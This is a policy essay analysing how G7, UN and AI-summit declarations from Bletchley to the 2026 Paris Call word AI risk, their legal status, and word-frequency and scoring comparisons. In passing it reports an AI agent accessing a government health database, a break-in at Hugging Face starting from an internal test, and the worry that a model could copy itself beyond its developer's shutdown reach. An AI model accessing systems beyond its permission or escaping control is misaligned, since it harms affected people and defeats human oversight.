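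The "G7 Evian AI meeting" that the Paris Call refers to was a working session with company heads. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders to discuss access to frontier models, cyberterrorism and threats to national security. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national-security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice.

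The other governments had just seen how suddenly they could lose access to American AI. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced US models. Because these governments were concerned about access, and the Hugging Face break-in was still a month away, they had less reason to write about losing control of the models.

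### What people said at the United Nations

France convened a Security Council meeting on 23 September, two days after the Call for Control. In *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, de Mooij (2026) described it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would make it a subject for the Council. The meeting was a briefing, so its strongest phrases came from individual speakers rather than the Council as a whole.

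Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, did use the word "catastrophic", telling ambassadors that the leading companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks", as The Next Web reported. He attributed the assessment to the companies but clearly shared it, since he also called the dangers "real and imminent" and told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

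Two of the company heads described the worst outcome differently. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Tech leaders to UN*, quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI, "if managed poorly", could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said who was at risk but not how the harm would happen, while Altman described a loss of control without saying what would follow. Both companies signed the Paris Call less than seven weeks later, but it includes neither remark.

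Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, endorsed the company heads' warning to governments that it could not be left to them "to prevent disaster from befalling the world", saying "they are right". Britain later signed the Paris Call. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the early atomic age and wanted rules that would "avoid the worst". Because both ministers were speaking for their states, their words are good evidence that the Paris Call's mild language understates what some of its signatories feared.

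Other governments were less receptive. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against blocs and "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models.

Russia's deputy representative came closer to the language of the Call for Control than either. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, records his view that reducing AI's risks means, first of all, ensuring human control over what it does. Governments can evidently agree on the phrase "human control" while wanting opposite things, since he wanted each state to decide on those controls for itself, while the leaders behind the Call for Control hoped for international standards and verification.

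Speakers had already used strong language in the Council chamber in September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, a summary of that debate, reported their warnings that misuse of AI or its use as a weapon "could also pose an existential threat to humanity".

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, varied his terms during the autumn. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 16 September he listed "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". "Runaway" suggests a loss of control, but "existential" probably does not mean extinction here, since inequality could ruin societies without ending the species. Quoting the phrase alongside the 2023 extinction statement without noting this difference could mislead readers.

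On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He could have meant that governments, workers or people in general were losing power.

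The next day he told the Security Council that putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not report him using the word for any other danger. In the same speech he repeated his request for a framework and called for "common baselines" for frontier systems, but did not describe what would happen if those systems escaped control. His November remarks are therefore evidence that he thought AI in nuclear command could be catastrophic, but little evidence of how he rated the danger from a frontier model in a company's data centre.

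The Barbados summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, saw this kind of language as a success and said the summit had heeded the Call for Control.

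| Occasion in 2026 | Whose words | Danger described | Strongest term for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 statement at Evian, 17 June | The G7 leaders | Effects on finance, jobs and cybersecurity | "Potential risks" |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Individual leaders and foreign ministers | AI systems escaping safeguards and human control | "Serious risks to safety and security" |
| Security Council, 23 September | Individual speakers | Loss of control and misuse | "A risk to humanity as a whole" |
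| Paris Call, 9 November | Governments and companies | Misuse, autonomy, misalignment and loss of control | "Serious harm", "large-scale damages", "cascading systemic risks" |
| Guterres in Barbados and New York, 23–24 November | The UN Secretary-General | Shifts of power, and AI in war and nuclear command | "A recipe for catastrophe", about nuclear command only |

### Is "loss of control" more exact than "catastrophic"?

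There is a good case that "loss of control" is a more useful description of the danger than "catastrophic". Engineers can test for loss of control and companies can report it, as with the dangers that the Seoul ministers described, whereas officials can't tell from the word "catastrophic" what to look for. The Hugging Face incident fits the description of loss of control, whether or not it was a catastrophe.

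Governments that disagree about the odds of disaster can also agree on the cause. A minister who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still be alarmed by an AI system accessing a health database. Australia's prime minister signed the Call for Control two days before the Council meeting. On the day of the meeting, he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database, as de Mooij recounts.

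The phrase leaves out how much harm a control failure would do, and many decisions depend on that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major control failure is 1% a year and that a safety rule would prevent it. If the failure would do $100 million of damage, the rule saves an average of $1 million a year, and a government might reasonably refuse to impose it if it cost companies $2 billion. But if the failure would kill a million people, the rule saves an average of 10,000 lives a year, and $2 billion looks cheap. The cause and the probability are the same in both cases, so a government can't tell which case it is in from a text that gives only the cause.

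This is a real weakness, though adding one adjective would only partly fix it. The Bletchley governments didn't attach a figure to "catastrophic" either, but their sentence does show that the outcomes extend well beyond a $100 million loss. Nothing in the Paris Call rules out such outcomes, but a finance minister with no background in the subject could read all of it without suspecting that some of its signatories were worried about the whole of humanity.

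Specialists may not notice that "catastrophic loss of control" is ambiguous. To people who fear that AI could permanently take over, "loss of control" already names the worst outcome, so "catastrophic" seems redundant, but someone who runs an IT department would take the same phrase to mean a few days of serious disruption. This ambiguity can be useful to the signatories of a joint text, because each can choose the meaning they prefer, but it makes the phrase less exact than its supporters think.

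The Call for Control's description of the danger is incomplete because it does not cover misuse. A model that helps terrorists exactly as they ask has not escaped anyone's control, but the result might be far worse than the incidents of summer 2026. The Paris Call, the November text, lists misuse separately and is therefore the better source for a full account of what could go wrong.

### How safety groups responded

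The Future of Life Institute soon restored the language about the stakes. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), said that dozens of leaders had called for action on "the catastrophic risks presented by the uncontrollable AI systems" that companies were racing to build. "Catastrophic" is Aguirre's own word, and he was describing a whole week of speeches and statements, including the Call for Control. His description would be wrong as a summary of the Call alone.

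His colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed the Call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. This reading is slightly generous, since the leaders only asked industry, governments and society to act. The signatories of the Paris Call stated outright six weeks later that no state, company or international organisation could manage all these risks by itself.

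Brakel called the proposed institution one of several "excellent first steps", but he wanted another cause of danger added. He asked governments to press companies to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, until research had made it safe. Neither call mentions recursive self-improvement. If he is right about the danger, this omission matters more than a missing adjective, because a model that improves itself could cross one capability threshold after another before states had finished convening.

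Brakel also warned governments against building "a liability shield" for AI companies. In the Paris Call's paragraph on "large-scale damages", the signatories want the law to protect people who suffer harm and also to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". That wording permits either a rule that makes developers pay in full or a cap on what they owe, since both would provide certainty, though Brakel would presumably object to the cap.

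CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted in her report that it set no shared risk limits. CeSIA's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would set common red lines and verify compliance, so that nobody had to rely on voluntary principles "doomed to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored".

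Red lines, like capability thresholds, concern what AI systems do or what people do with them. CeSIA helped to organise the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a global call for red lines that also warns of "unprecedented dangers", including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. More than 300 prominent people backed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Their support shows that a short public appeal can describe both causes and consequences, although former ministers do not need cabinet approval for their wording.

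## What the verbs and qualifiers commit states to

A declaration can describe a danger more strongly or more mildly than it commits states to act on it. What it commits them to depends on whether it is a treaty, which verb introduces each promise and which qualifiers narrow it. The AI declarations are almost certainly political commitments, which states mean to keep but which create no legal obligation. The governments did not state this in the texts, so readers have to infer it.

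### How courts tell a treaty from a political commitment

If a state breaks a treaty, it breaks international law, and the states it has wronged can demand a remedy. Other states can protest a broken political commitment or stop cooperating, but they have no legal claim.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", "whatever its particular designation". A text called a declaration can therefore be a treaty if the states intended it to create legal rights and obligations. Courts infer that intention from the wording and the circumstances. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has applied this test to two texts that did not look like treaties and reached opposite results.

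The first was a joint communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued at a press conference after meeting in Brussels on 31 May 1975. Their countries disagreed over rights to the Aegean seabed, and the prime ministers announced that they had "decided" that the Court should resolve the question. Neither man signed or initialled the text. Greece sued in 1976, arguing that the French words *décidé* (decided) and *doivent être résolus* (must be resolved) expressed a decision and an obligation. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was evidently not an international agreement.

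The International Court of Justice (1978) rejected Turkey's general point because it knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being a binding agreement. It based its decision on the communiqué's "actual terms" and the "particular circumstances" in which the prime ministers had agreed it, which favoured Turkey. In February 1975 Turkey had offered only to go to court jointly, after the two sides had negotiated a special agreement defining the dispute. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which was hard to reconcile with an immediate and unqualified promise to accept a lawsuit. In the diplomatic exchanges that followed, Greece had never cited the communiqué as giving it the right to sue alone. The judges found by 12 votes to 2 that they had no jurisdiction, but left open what else the communiqué might imply.

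In the second case, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate in a territorial dispute between Bahrain and Qatar, and allowed the dispute to go to the Court after that. When Qatar sued, Bahrain argued that the minutes only recorded a negotiation. Its foreign minister declared that he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution he could not have done so.

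In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by 15 votes to 1 that minutes signed by ministers from Qatar and Bahrain were an international agreement, because they recorded commitments that both governments had accepted, some with immediate effect. Minutes that only summarised the discussion would not have been an agreement. The judges saw no need to consider what either minister had intended, and Bahrain's minister could not redefine the text after signing it. Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the UN, but the judges thought this made no difference to whether the minutes were binding.

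The "intention" in the legal test is therefore the one a reader can find in the text and its setting, whatever the signatories privately thought. A minister who signs a declaration full of definite promises can't make it a political statement by saying later that they meant it only as one, and a host can't make a list of shared concerns legally binding by calling it historic.

### How drafters signal that a text is not binding

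Foreign ministries try to avoid such disputes by keeping one vocabulary for treaties and another for non-binding texts. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the UK foreign ministry, set out the British approach in *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*. In a non-binding text, "shall" becomes "will", "obligations" become "commitments", "parties" become "participants", "agree" becomes "decide" or "accept", and "enters into force" becomes "comes into effect". Drafters may also add a sentence stating that the text creates no rights or obligations under international law.

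The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* similarly advises American negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", but it differs from British practice on "will". For the United States, "will" does not necessarily mean that a promise is non-binding, so officials recommend "should" or "intend to". A British and an American official could therefore read the same sentence containing "will" differently.

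Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade lists joint communiqués among the usual forms for what it calls instruments of less-than-treaty status, and its *Guidance Note* puts "Joint Statement" in its column of non-binding wording. After the Aegean case, these classifications can only be presumptions. They are useful evidence of what trained drafters normally mean by a word, but a court would still look at the whole text.

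By these standards, the Bletchley Declaration is carefully drafted as a non-treaty document. It does not use "shall", "agree" or "undertake", and it includes no procedure for ratification or for settling disputes. Those who joined the Paris declaration in 2025 and the New Delhi declaration in 2026 called themselves "participants". The New Delhi declaration also describes several of the initiatives it mentions as "voluntary and non-binding", but it does not apply the phrase to itself. An AFP report published by TRT World, *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026), applies the phrase to the whole declaration, which is a fair inference.

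The Paris Call is the hardest case because its wording gives some support to the argument that it is a treaty. Its signatories wrote "we agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations", and both British and American guidance reserves the verb "agree" for treaties. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards, and the text has no disclaimer.

The evidence that the text is not a treaty is much stronger. Companies signed it in their own names alongside states, whereas the Vienna Convention covers agreements between states. Its main promise is to establish a framework for cooperation, and the signatories described much of that framework with "would" and "could". The Élysée labelled the text a press release and the Dutch government labelled it a diplomatic statement, which also suggests that it is not a treaty. Labels are weak evidence after the Qatar case, but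 nothing in the text or the known circumstances contradicts these ones.

### The verbs, from weak to strong

The official guidance separates treaty words from other words but does not rank the verbs used in AI declarations, so the ranking below follows their ordinary meaning. One way to compare the verbs is by what a government would have to do, or fail to do, before others could fairly accuse it of breaking its word.

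| Verb | What a government does by using it | What would contradict it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Registers that something exists, without approving it | Almost nothing | Paris Statement, on the companies' voluntary commitments |
| Recognise | Accepts that something is true or important | Denying it later | New Delhi, on the importance of security in AI systems |
| Affirm | Declares a view as its own | Denying it, or acting plainly against it | Bletchley, on the urgency of understanding the risks |
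| Plan | Announces an intention that it may revise | Making no attempt | Seoul ministers, on thresholds |
| Resolve | Announces a firm decision | Dropping it without a good reason | Bletchley, on cooperation over frontier risks |
| Commit | Gives others a promise they can rely on | Not doing what it promised | Paris Call, on safety standards |

The difference between "recognise" and "affirm" is small, and drafters often choose between them for variety. The largest increase in commitment is from "affirm" to "plan", because a government can note, recognise or affirm something without acting on it.

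When a sentence contains several verbs, the main one sets the strength of the promise. At Bletchley, the governments wrote that "we recognise that countries should consider the importance of" proportionate regulation that favours innovation. A government could satisfy this by considering such regulation without adopting it. In the Paris Call, developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management. They have only recognised that such a mandate is important, despite the strict wording of "must mandate".

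In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers were evidently more comfortable making promises about benefits than about severe risks. In the text reprinted by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they described themselves as "committed" four times: to supporting AI-driven innovation, widening access to AI resources, promoting AI education and advancing AI technologies. They did not use the word in the section on safety, where they mostly recognised, acknowledged and affirmed things. This is not enough to conclude that they cared more about education than about biological weapons, since a commitment to "supporting an environment conducive to" innovation is too vague for anyone to show that a minister had broken it.

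A strong verb commits states to little when the promised action is vague. The endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration "remain committed" to "advancing our shared aspirations", and it is hard to imagine what would break that promise. They also "take note of" an initiative six times in the same text.

### What the qualifiers do

The most common qualifier is "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which appears five times in the Bletchley Declaration. It leaves each government to decide whether a promise applies in a given case. Governments have good reasons to want this discretion. No state can sensibly promise to act on a risk that may prove imaginary, and a measure that is lawful in Singapore may be unlawful in Germany. But the Declaration did not require governments to explain their decisions. If they had been required to publish their reasons whenever they judged action inappropriate, the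 qualifier would have been much less of a loophole.

Other qualifiers limit what a promise requires. "Based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" lets states pursue the same aim with different rules. "With the ambition of" requires a government only to try to achieve a result. "Consistent with existing practices" limits a promise the most, because it can reduce the promise to what the party was already doing.

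A qualifier's position matters as much as its wording. The Paris Call's developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" without any qualifier. In the same sentence, they promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test a model could argue that continuing to refuse was consistent with its existing practices, but it would find it much harder to defend refusing to disclose a known risk.

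### Six clauses compared

The table breaks down six clauses on frontier AI or voluntary safety measures. The two Paris Call clauses appear separately because different parties made them.

| Text | Actor | Verb | Action | Qualifier | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Resolve | Cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks | "As appropriate", on acting only | None |
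| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers, working with companies and others | Plan | Identify thresholds for severe risk and develop proposals | "With the ambition of" | Before the French summit of February 2025 |
| Paris Statement | Participants | Note | None of their own; companies had made the commitments | "Voluntary" | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | Countries and international organisations | Recognise the importance of | None of their own; "industry-led" measures | "Voluntary" | None |
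| Paris Call, on standards | "We", governments and companies together | Commit | Ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards | Only standards "established or recognized" by national authorities | None |
| Paris Call, on shutdown | Developers of frontier models | Commit | Put in place mechanisms to shut down model operations | "Within their control" | None |

In the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, governments resolve "to intensify and sustain our cooperation" in order to identify, understand and, when appropriate, act on frontier risks. Because the commitment is to cooperate for these purposes, a government that kept sending officials to meetings could reasonably claim to have kept its word. If its own laboratory found a model that could guide a novice through making nerve gas, keeping the finding to itself would be hard to reconcile with a resolve to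 cooperate in understanding such risks. But the government could share the finding, do nothing more and still comply with the Declaration, provided it judged that action was not appropriate.

The Seoul ministers used a weaker verb and qualified it. They planned to collaborate, with the ambition of developing proposals "for consideration" rather than adoption. But theirs is the only one of the six clauses with a deadline, and it specifies a product, so anyone could see that the proposals were missing when the Paris summit opened. It is harder to tell when the stronger Bletchley promise to cooperate has failed.

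The Paris Statement "notes" the companies' commitments, the same verb the Seoul Declaration had used nine months earlier, on the day the companies made them. The wording is not a downgrade, because governments had never done more than note these commitments in the summit texts. The New Delhi wording is slightly warmer. It recognises the importance of voluntary measures by industry in general, but it names no particular commitment and does not ask any company to make one.

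The Paris Call's clause on safety standards has the strongest wording of the six, but its value depends on which standards exist. Where a standard is already law, the promise adds little because a company has to comply anyway. It adds more where a national authority has only "recognized" a voluntary standard, because the company could otherwise ignore it. If the relevant country has neither kind of standard, the company has nothing to comply with, and the clause does not require any government to write one.

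It is also unclear which country is relevant. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States did not sign. A British regulator might argue that its standards apply to any model people use in Britain, while a company might answer that it follows the authorities in its home country. The clause calls for independent evaluation "across the model lifecycle" without adding "as appropriate", but the developers' paragraph contains many such qualifiers. Lawyers usually give priority to the more specific of two conflicting provisions, which here would favour the companies.

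The shutdown clause is clearer. A developer with no means of stopping a model during training would be breaking its promise. However, developers did not specify when they would use the mechanism they promised to have, and their examples include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as full shutdowns. The phrase "within their control" is reasonable for a model whose weights the public can download, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. But it also excludes the case that worries specialists most, in which a model copies itself to a server that the developer cannot reach.

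After the meeting, Macron announced in a post that Stanciuc reproduced that he had obtained commitments "from all" on evaluating models, sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers responsible. Some of the verbs in the text are weaker. Policy makers only "recognize the need" for clearer laws on legal responsibility for large-scale damages, and the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether" a new mechanism for cooperation over incidents would help.

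### Which systems the promises cover

Even a firm promise may not cover the system that causes the harm. The Paris Statement of 2025 opens with a note that it concerns "civil applications and use of AI only", "in line with the approach of previous Summits", though neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain such a limit. Under the Paris note, the statement would not cover an AI system that helped to launch missiles by mistake. It is less clear whether it would cover a civil chatbot that an army adapted for choosing targets.

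At Seoul, ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out models that a company uses only internally. When they later discussed outside evaluations and thresholds for severe risk, they referred to frontier models without this qualifier, so the statement as a whole is not limited to released models.

The Paris Call's developers closed part of this gap by promising shutdown mechanisms "including during training and internal use". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in an internal test at OpenAI, which a framework for commercially available models could easily fail to cover. A mechanism covering internal use would at least have been relevant, but its success would have depended on how quickly someone noticed the problem and decided to use it.

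### The claim that non-binding words change nothing

Sceptics can point out that no court enforces these texts, that five of the six clauses above have no deadline, and that governments missed the deadline in the sixth. Vague promises may also make later ones vaguer. According to the AFP report in TRT World, analysts expected no concrete commitments from the New Delhi text, partly because earlier summits had produced only vague ones.

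But governments act as though the words matter. While the EU was approving the Paris Statement, Italy recorded a reservation about joining a voluntary platform. In the Doha negotiations, Bahrain insisted on changing "either of the two parties" to "the two parties" in minutes that it later called a simple record. This proves only that officials think wording may matter, and some of that is professional caution. Still, states are unlikely to spend scarce negotiating time on words they expect everyone to ignore.

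A non-binding text can still have effects. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* explains that such texts can create moral and political incentives to comply, and can lay out the expected terms of a later binding agreement. Australian guidance also allows for indirect effects, since its definition rules out only legal obligations that an instrument creates "of its own force". If a parliament copied the Paris Call's shutdown clause into a statute, for example, developers in that country would face penalties for ignoring it.

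The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is working on general conclusions about these texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented the first five in June on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. The committee defined a non-binding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. It included "as such" because such an agreement might still be legally relevant in other ways, which the Commission will consider at later sessions. Some members gave treaty interpretation as an example. If all the parties to a treaty later agree on what a term means, that agreement can guide interpretation even if it is not itself binding.

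In their statement's paragraph on chemical and biological weapons, the Seoul ministers stressed "acting consistently with" the conventions that ban them. A government might one day cite this wording to argue that the conventions require states to control AI models that could help people make such weapons. Nobody could make that argument if the statement had not mentioned the conventions, but it would be weak on its own. Only 27 countries and the EU agreed to the statement, far fewer than have joined either convention, and they did not express a view on what the conventions mean.

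The sceptics' claim is therefore too strong in general, though it may be accurate for particular clauses. For example, a government that has "noted" a voluntary commitment has not made a commitment that others could later hold it to.

### The claim that admitting the danger creates a duty to prevent it

The opposite claim is that the Bletchley sentence has legal consequences because it shows that 28 countries knew AI might cause catastrophic harm. States' duties sometimes depend on what they know. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The judges found that Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

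These duties do not come from political declarations. They come from treaties and from general international law, which continue to apply to states that sign non-binding texts, as Fife reported the Commission's members emphasising. The declaration would serve only as evidence. Suppose that an AI agent run by a company in one country shuts down hospitals in another, and the second country brings a claim against the first. It would have to establish roughly the following:

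1. The first country had a legal duty to prevent this kind of harm from its territory.
2. It knew of the danger, or should have known.
3. It could have taken reasonable steps and did not.
4. Those steps would probably have prevented the harm or reduced it.

The Bletchley Declaration helps with the second point but hardly with the others, and even on the second it is rather general. Albania's failure concerned one minefield in one channel, whereas the Bletchley sentence concerns a whole class of models. Courts often want something more specific. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. A country defending itself in the hospital case would reply that it knew AI could be dangerous but had no reason to suspect this company's agent.

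The claimant would probably have better evidence than the signature. By late 2026, a government with a frontier developer on its territory could hardly claim ignorance, given Britain's discussion papers of October 2023, scientists' published warnings and the reports of break-ins. The signature is most useful against a state that has put little else on record. It also has some value against the United States and China, which accepted the Bletchley sentence but have not signed the Paris Call.

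If a state's legal responsibility depends on what it knew, the Paris Call's passage on incident reporting may eventually have more legal weight than any statement about catastrophe. A ministry that received a company's report in March describing how a particular model had escaped its safeguards would find it very hard to argue in June that it could not have foreseen a second escape. A legal adviser might therefore want to keep the reporting duty vague. The signatories only recognised the value of such reports.

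An acknowledgement can gain political force when later texts build on it, as happened with one part of the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration states that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. At Seoul, leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of these companies, and ministers reaffirmed it the next day. In the Paris Call, companies joined governments in affirming "the principle of responsibility and accountability for all actors", and developers attached specific promises to it.

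Some later summit texts praised the Bletchley meeting, but none repeated or reaffirmed its warning about catastrophic harm. In the Doha minutes, by contrast, the ministers began by reaffirming what they had already agreed, and the judges counted that reaffirmation among the commitments. A state that wanted to preserve the Bletchley warning could have asked for a similar line in any later text.

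## How to test whether the language softened, and why

People who say the language of AI declarations softened after Bletchley may mean that governments dropped the word "catastrophic", that they wrote less about danger of any kind, or that they became vaguer about what could go wrong and who should prevent it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Word counts can show whether governments dropped a term or wrote less about danger. To find out whether they became vaguer, a reader has to ask the same questions of every text, including what harms it describes and who it says should prevent them.

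### Counting the words

The counts below come from the full English texts: the UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Paris Statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), the New Delhi Declaration of the AI Impact Summit, the Finnish president's copy of the Call for Control, and the Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call. The counts exclude titles, headings and the lists of parties at the end. "Risk" includes "risks" and compounds such as "risk-based", but "safety" does not include "safe". Text lengths are approximate, and figures in brackets are rates per thousand words.

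| Text | Words | "Catastrophic" | "Severe" | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1,135 | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 1,770 | 0 | 8 (4.5) | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 0 |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 790 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.1) | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
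| Call for Control, September 2026 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 5 (20.8) | 3 (12.5) | 0 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 880 | 0 | 0 | 13 (14.8) | 4 (4.5) | 1 (1.1) |

Small differences in the counting rules change the results. The Carnegie India essay's count of 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration evidently includes three uses of "safe" as well as 12 of "safety".

Governments dropped the word "catastrophic", which appears once in the Bletchley Declaration and in none of the five later texts. But a single use is weak statistical evidence that the language softened. The six texts total about 5,700 words, and the Bletchley Declaration makes up a fifth of that, so one "catastrophic" placed at random would be in the Bletchley text one time in five. The drafting history is a better reason than the count to take the word's disappearance seriously, because the leaked Bletchley draft shows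 that negotiators reworked the sentence around it.

Chance is much less likely to explain the figures for "risk". At Bletchley's rate, the Paris Statement would use the word 12 or 13 times and the New Delhi Declaration 14 times, but the Paris Statement uses it once and the New Delhi Declaration doesn't use it at all. Governments therefore wrote far less about danger in these two documents, though the rate was almost back to Bletchley's by the Paris Call of November 2026.

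The language softened suddenly rather than gradually, with the rate of "risk" falling by 90% between Seoul and Paris. Anda Bologa, who wrote about the New Delhi summit for CEPA, a Washington think tank, called it "the culmination of a gradual shift" that had passed through Seoul and Paris. She was right that the New Delhi Declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". But "safety" was slightly more frequent at Seoul than at Bletchley. "Risk" was less frequent at Seoul, mainly because the ministers added sections on innovation and inclusivity. It appears 14 times in their safety section of about 650 words, or more than 20 times per thousand words, but not at all in the innovation section.

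### Scoring the texts

A count cannot distinguish a government that warns of a risk from one that mentions the word in passing. Six yes-or-no questions give a better idea of how much each text tells the reader:

- **Degree of harm.** Do the signatories attach a harm term, such as "serious", "severe" or "catastrophic", to AI?
- **Cause.** Do they name or describe misuse, or a failure of human control?
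- **Threshold.** Do they tie any action to a level of risk or capability, even if they leave the level for later?
- **Responsible actor.** Do they single out someone who has to keep AI systems safe? A general "we" is not enough.
- **Deadline.** Do they give a date or event by which someone should finish a task?
- **Means of checking.** Do they call for anyone other than the developer to test models, or to verify what the parties do?

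| Text | Degree | Cause | Threshold | Actor | Deadline | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Paris Statement | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Call for Control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
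| Paris Call | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |

Some of these answers are close calls. The Seoul Ministerial Statement gets a yes for thresholds, although the ministers only planned to identify them, and a yes for checking because it recognises their role in promoting "credible external evaluations". The Bletchley Declaration includes "tools for safety testing" in its agenda but does not ask for outside testers. The Paris statement names information integrity as something AI could harm, without naming a cause. The New Delhi declaration mentions "industry-led voluntary measures", which gives companies a role but no responsibility.

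A stricter reader could count a threshold only if the text states its level, which none of them does, and count a means of checking only if it checks the parties' promises. Seoul, the Call for Control and the Paris Call would then each score 4, and Bletchley 3. The order of these four texts therefore depends on how strict the rules are, but Paris and New Delhi score 0 either way.

The scores and the counts differ most clearly for Seoul. The Seoul ministers answered twice as many of the six questions as the Bletchley governments had, although the count for "catastrophic" and the lower rate for "risk" both suggest a retreat.

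The 2026 Paris Call uses the word "safety" at a lower rate than the 2025 Paris Statement, but that doesn't show that its signatories cared less about safety. The Paris Call uses the word for standards that they committed to follow. In the Paris Statement, it appears in the name of the Bletchley summit, in praise of earlier cooperation, in a list of topics and in the phrase "Trust and Safety".

The scoring favours detailed administrative texts over stark warnings, because only one of the six questions concerns how bad the harm could be. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 would score a single point, for degree. For readers who mainly want to know whether governments still acknowledge the worst outcomes, the first column and the wording behind each yes are more useful than the totals. Only Bletchley's yes rests on the word "catastrophic".

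### Errors of comparison

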